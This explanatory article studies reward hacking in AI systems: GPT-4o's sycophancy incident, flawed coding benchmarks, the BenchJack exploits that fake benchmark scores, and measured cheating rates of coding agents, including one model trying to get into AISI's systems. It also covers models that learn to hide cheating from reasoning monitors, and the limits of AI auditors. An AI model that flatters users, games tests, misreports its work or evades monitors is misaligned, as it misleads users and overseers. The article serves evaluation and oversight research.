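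It is uncertain how much of this applies to the strongest models of late 2026. The 2022 curves come from models of the GPT-3 generation, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could. In the newer experiments, researchers trained or tested mostly small models on known kinds of hacking. Stronger models make better judges, but they may also find failures that the benchmarks don't include. The finding that the true score can start to fall while the proxy keeps rising has held across several methods and model sizes, and it is much more likely to apply to stronger models than any particular α, β or error rate is.

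### Four days in April

In April 2025, about 500 million people used OpenAI's ChatGPT every week. The default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. One of these updates caused it to flatter users, a fault that researchers call *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

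| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model isn't behaving as intended and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

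OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to press thumbs-up when an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

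An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from the thumbs signal. A flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the totals are

candid: 0.8 − 0.3w  flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid answer wins as long as w is below one third. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.1. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so both teams report their change is safe. Together the changes raise w to 0.4, and training begins to favor flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each change in the update, which also involved memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial by itself.

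### What the checks measured

The update went through OpenAI's normal review. Its results generally looked good on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects like math, coding and personality. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new model seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for misuse by malicious users, but flattery harms users who have no bad intent.

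Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new model before its release, said that it felt slightly off. This was the check that worked, but the warning was vague. The testers were more concerned about tone and style, and sycophancy was not explicitly on their list, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to the testers' impression and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

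OpenAI treated the A/B test as evidence about users' interests, but the test was barely independent of the training. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had just added to the reward. A model trained to collect more thumbs-up will probably do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Volkswagen's cars passed a second laboratory test for much the same reason, though OpenAI wasn't trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A user can enjoy praise for a bad plan and regret following the plan months later, after the test has ended.

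It is harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved, because OpenAI hasn't reported how often they had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If that happened with every release, ignoring them was understandable. Still, delaying a good update for a week of further tests would have done little harm, while releasing a bad one exposed hundreds of millions of people to it.

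OpenAI's checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy, and its research projects on related problems weren't part of that process. Such a test can work like a stress test of an evaluator. The tester shows the model an essay and says "I wrote this", then shows it the same essay in a new conversation and says that a stranger wrote it. The tester doesn't need to know whether the essay is good. If the model praises 80% of the essays in the first case and 50% in the second, the user's claim of authorship accounts for the 30-point difference. With 200 essays, the margin of error is under 10 points, so a difference that large would be hard to miss.

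People noticed the flattery within days of the update's release, and OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up. Users caught the fault quickly only because it was obvious. A model that flattered people only slightly more than before might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also promised an optional trial phase for volunteers and clearer notes about each update's known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

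The commitment on blocking addresses the central failure, because the testers had a usable warning and no rule required OpenAI to act on it. The other measures are weaker. Volunteers for a trial are probably enthusiasts, who may not react like ordinary users. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up, but it still measures whether people are pleased, and some people stay pleased with bad advice. OpenAI also still judges its own releases.

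### Flattery since then

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its system card, the report released with the model, included results for sycophancy. On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In a random sample of real replies, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The random sample is more convincing because it covers what people actually ask. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, which made that score a target as well. A model could learn to avoid phrases the grader marks as flattery and still tell people what they want to hear, so an independent measurement with a different method would be useful.

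In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the flattering model more. This suggests that the problem with thumbs-up ratings isn't confined to one update. If people sincerely prefer flattery, collecting more ratings won't show whether the advice was good.

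Automatic detectors don't yet fill this gap. The sycophancy examples in RH-Detect are in a separate multiple-choice part, where Quan and colleagues found that a small untrained model scored 0.587, little better than guessing. Training the model on questions from that part raised its score to 0.999, but training it on the open-ended examples of other kinds of hacking lowered it to 0.445. A clean result from a detector trained on rigged tests and padded answers is therefore no evidence that a chatbot doesn't flatter its users.

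## Adversarial audits of AI: benchmarks and coding agents

Code should be easier to judge than flattery, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. AI developers rely on this when they compare models on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems with automatic grading. Developers have good reason to want high scores, because they publish them when they release a model and customers use them to choose between models.

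The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem is a real request, usually to fix a bug, that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 public software projects. A *coding agent*, a language model that can edit files and run commands, gets the request and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some failed before the original fix and should now pass. Others passed both before and after it, and these check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

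Passing the tests is an imperfect proxy for a good repair. A faulty test may reject good code or accept bad code. The model may have seen the fix during training, since the projects are public. The agent may also make the tests pass without repairing anything, which is reward hacking. NIST, the American standards institute, points out that agents are especially hard to evaluate because running code and using the internet give them many unintended ways to finish a task.

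Code that passes a sound test without cheating may still fall short of what a project needs. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review AI solutions that had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The agents could not revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, so the figure probably somewhat understates their usefulness.

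### The problems that OpenAI's model kept failing

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that seemed fair after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown.

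It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for something the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

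In one case, the tests require a function name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but only one of them is in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI examined, all of which its model kept failing. Tests that reject correct work can make a good model keep failing, so this selection favors faulty problems and the figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems are all sound, the faulty share is 82 out of 500, or about 16%. The selection would also rarely include problems whose tests accept bad code, because the model would pass them.

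The faults OpenAI found make scores too low. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, barely above the record at the time. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of roughly which software version had introduced it.

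OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each problem to find out what they had memorized. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did this given only a problem's ID. Memorization inflates scores, but the probes don't measure by how much, because a model that memorized a fix might have found it anyway. Since faulty tests lower scores and memorization raises them, even the sign of the proxy gap is uncertain.

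OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, 18 months after it released the benchmark, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found less memorization. OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so it was not a neutral auditor, but it published examples that outsiders can check.

### Perfect scores without solving anything

In April 2026, Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had built an agent that exploited weaknesses in the grading of eight well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. Without solving a single task, the agent scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% and 73% on the other two.

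The team's paper, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describes an automatic auditor named BenchJack, which works in three steps:

1. It maps how the benchmark runs and marks each place where the grader handles something that the tested agent could have altered.
2. It checks the design against eight kinds of flaw known from past incidents, such as leaving the answers where the agent can reach them.
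3. It builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure, using only information and actions that an ordinary agent would have.

The last step makes a false alarm unlikely, because an exploit either raises the score or it doesn't. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and listed 219 flaws. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task. The most damaging ones came from letting the agent and the grader share an environment, or from trusting test results that the agent could change. (The paper misreports OpenAI's audit as finding tests that wrong solutions could pass. OpenAI's finding was that correct solutions failed.)

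A second agent then repaired the benchmarks. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, the share of tasks it could fake had dropped by more than half on only four of them. The researchers argue that some of these weaknesses are design choices, and that no patch can help if the agent and the grader run in the same process. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them. Zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and it may well have shared blind spots with the repairer, since both ran on Anthropic's Claude Code.

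Like the undercover tests at airports, these audits prove that something can get through but don't measure how often it does. In at least one real case, the developer of a model called IQuest-Coder reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had found about a quarter of its correct answers in the project's history, where the original fixes were stored. Had it failed those problems instead, its score would have been about 61%.

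An agent with internet access can also look up the fix. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis has given zero to attempts on the Terminal-Bench benchmark when it finds that the agent fetched a reference solution from the web. Another remedy is to run the same agent offline. If its score drops from 80% to 70%, at most ten points came from copying solutions, and probably fewer, because the agent also loses access to online documentation, which programmers normally use.

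### How often agents cheat when they can

METR found many early cases of reward hacking by hand. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), its staff looked for suspiciously high scores on research tasks and read what the model had done. In the three groups of tasks where this turned up cheating, they then read every run and found far more. Checking only the highest scores misses failed attempts to cheat and cheating that produces an ordinary score.

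Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since counted attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Cheating means going outside the rules, for example by attacking the computer that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked had tried it. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these as lower bounds because the AI monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

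Unlike those tests, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) was built to tempt models to cheat. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, includes a clue that leads to a shortcut, and defines which act counts as cheating. In one task, the agent must work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and the image file's hidden data names a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the name is fine, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. In the coding tasks, the project's history contains the original fix, and looking for it also counts as cheating.

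| Agent | All ten categories | Coding only | All categories, with "Don't cheat!" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 59% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | not reported |

For most of these agents, the coding figure is much lower than the average. Developers may have trained hardest against cheating on code because everyone was looking for it there, but the benchmark can't test that.

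The overall rates describe agents under unusual pressure, because honest work can't succeed in several categories. The checker for a puzzle-counting task rejects the true count, and the one for protein design accepts only a few planted sequences. After its seventh rejected design, Claude Opus 5 found a colleague's file, wrote that it shouldn't look at the file, and opened it in the next step. A person told seven times that good work had failed might be tempted too. A rate of 47% under these conditions doesn't imply that an agent cheats on about half of its ordinary assignments.

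The results also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on the software that connects a model to its tools. In a related chess test, the original prompt said the aim was to beat the best chess programs, which no agent can do without help. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to say that the test was about playing "other players", GPT-6 Astra's rate of consulting a forbidden chess engine fell from 90% to 15%. Changing the connecting software raised Muse Spark 1.3's average from 42% to 97%. A buyer who compares two agents by their published rates should therefore check that the testers ran both in the setup the buyer intends to use.

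### Have the newest models stopped cheating?

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes 25 reward-hacking scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each did so 4.1% of the time. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

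GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's test can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's 47% on CheatBench, because the tests differ as well as the models. Three models appear in both tests, and all of them scored lower on Gray Swan's, at between 37% and 84% of their CheatBench rates. If GPT-6 Astra had followed the same pattern, it would have scored between roughly 17% and 40% on Gray Swan's test. That is still far above 0.8%, so some improvement on this kind of test seems likely. However, OpenAI's own report on the new model, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment evaluations.

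CheatBench allows a cleaner comparison between two Claude models, both run with Anthropic's own software. Excluding flattery, which the benchmark measures differently, Claude Opus 5 had an average cheating rate of 49%, and its successor, Opus 5.5, had a rate of about 11%. Newer models don't always cheat less, however. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than the newer GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found.

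A lower measured rate of cheating could mean that the model cheats less, hides it better, or behaves well because it recognizes the test. There is some evidence for the last two explanations. OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found more signs that the model recognized when it was being tested.

Training can teach a model to hide its cheating. Landymore's *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* describes an experiment in which OpenAI penalized a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A model can also leave its cheating out of its reasoning without any plan to deceive. According to *Why do models task game*, models that misreport their work often write nothing more incriminating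 beforehand than a statement that they will now summarize it. Asking the model directly doesn't solve this. In AISI's tests, models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed.

The evidence on how recognizing a test affects agents is mixed. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the rest. One would expect the opposite if awareness made agents behave. But an agent that has just found a conveniently placed answer file has both more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat, which could produce this difference on its own. The comparison also misses any suspicions that agents didn't write down. Anthropic cautions that even a model that never mentions a test in its transcripts may act differently outside one.

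Two changes to the measurement would help to separate the explanations. One is to record what the agent does, such as which files it opens, in addition to having a judge read its account. The other is to plant the same shortcut in a task that looks like real work. Here are invented cheating rates for three models that all look equally honest on an ordinary test:

| | Obvious test, judge reads the account | Obvious test, log of actions | Realistic task, log of actions |
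|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats less | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Hides it better | 1% | 12% | 12% |
| Recognizes the test | 1% | 1% | 12% |

CheatBench already judges agents largely by their actions, so the low cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is unlikely to come only from the model leaving cheating out of its written reasoning. But the benchmark can't rule out that the model recognized the tests. Realistic tasks are hard to build because a strong model may notice small signs of staging that its testers overlook. Logs also cover only the shortcuts that someone thought to record, and Wang and colleagues at Berkeley cite a case in which a model deleted its exploit after using it. The most convincing evidence would be a random sample of real assignments, checked by people who can tell whether the work is sound. Such checks are expensive, and on real work nobody knows in advance which shortcuts are available.

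### AI systems as auditors

People can't read every step of millions of agent runs, so developers and evaluators have other AI models read them first. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared several detectors with human review. An AI judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and adding tests the agents hadn't seen improved detection only slightly.

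False alarms are the main drawback of using AI models to audit other agents. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a 2026 study in which AI models audited logs of other agents' work and raised three false alarms for every two real catches. GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking but missed some subtle cases. The auditors also caught 71–81% of *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on purpose, but all of those examples were synthetic.

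At that ratio, two in five alarms are correct. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, 5,000 alarms take about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks, and 500 of those hours go to runs with nothing wrong. That may be acceptable before the release of a major model, but it isn't practical for a company that wants to check its agents' work every day. Tired reviewers may also start dismissing alarms without reading them properly.

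Many false alarms probably come from honest failure. An agent that misunderstands a task may skip steps, write code that handles only the examples it was given and report success, all of which can look like cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested whether three AI monitors could tell the two apart and found that a more capable monitor did this better. The strongest could do the task itself in nine of ten attempts, while the others succeeded in two and none. An auditor who can't solve a problem presumably has trouble telling a bad attempt from a trick. If so, auditors will have to improve as fast as the agents they check.

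A second auditor can reduce the amount of human review, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offered agents optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. A Claude judge and a GPT judge agreed on 87% to 98% of runs, depending on the agent. The runs on which they disagreed are a sensible place for people to start reading.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) tests detectors on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agent runs with 3,632 hacks and 2,352 honest successes. Lowering a detector's false-alarm rate makes it miss more hacks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest runs, AI judges caught 62% of the hacks when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when they saw only its actions. A tiny detector trained for the study, which runs on a laptop and costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run, caught 83%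 at the same false-alarm rate, but only 9% when the reasoning was removed. A version trained on actions alone caught 23%. The agents had been told to hack, and an AI had edited the signs of that out of their reasoning, so spontaneous hacking may be easier or harder to detect.

Cheap detectors thus depend most on the evidence that a model can most easily learn to leave out. The AI judges lose less, but they still lose a lot. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs and agents cheated in 1,000 of them, a rate similar to those AISI found:

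| What the judge can read | Hacks caught | False alarms | Runs for people to check | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | 620 | 450 | 1,070 | 380 |
| Actions only | 440 | 450 | 890 | 560 |

Reviewers who read only the flagged runs will not see the 380 hacks that the judge missed, and cannot tell how many there are. They could estimate the number by also reading a random sample of the unflagged runs, much like Gujarat's back-checks. In this example, about 4% of the unflagged runs contain a hack, so a sample of 300 should include around 13. Repeating the sample for each new model would also track the judge's performance. If the share of missed hacks grows from one model to the next while the number of alarms falls, the agents are getting better at hiding their hacks, but a company that counted only the alarms would conclude that they had become more honest.
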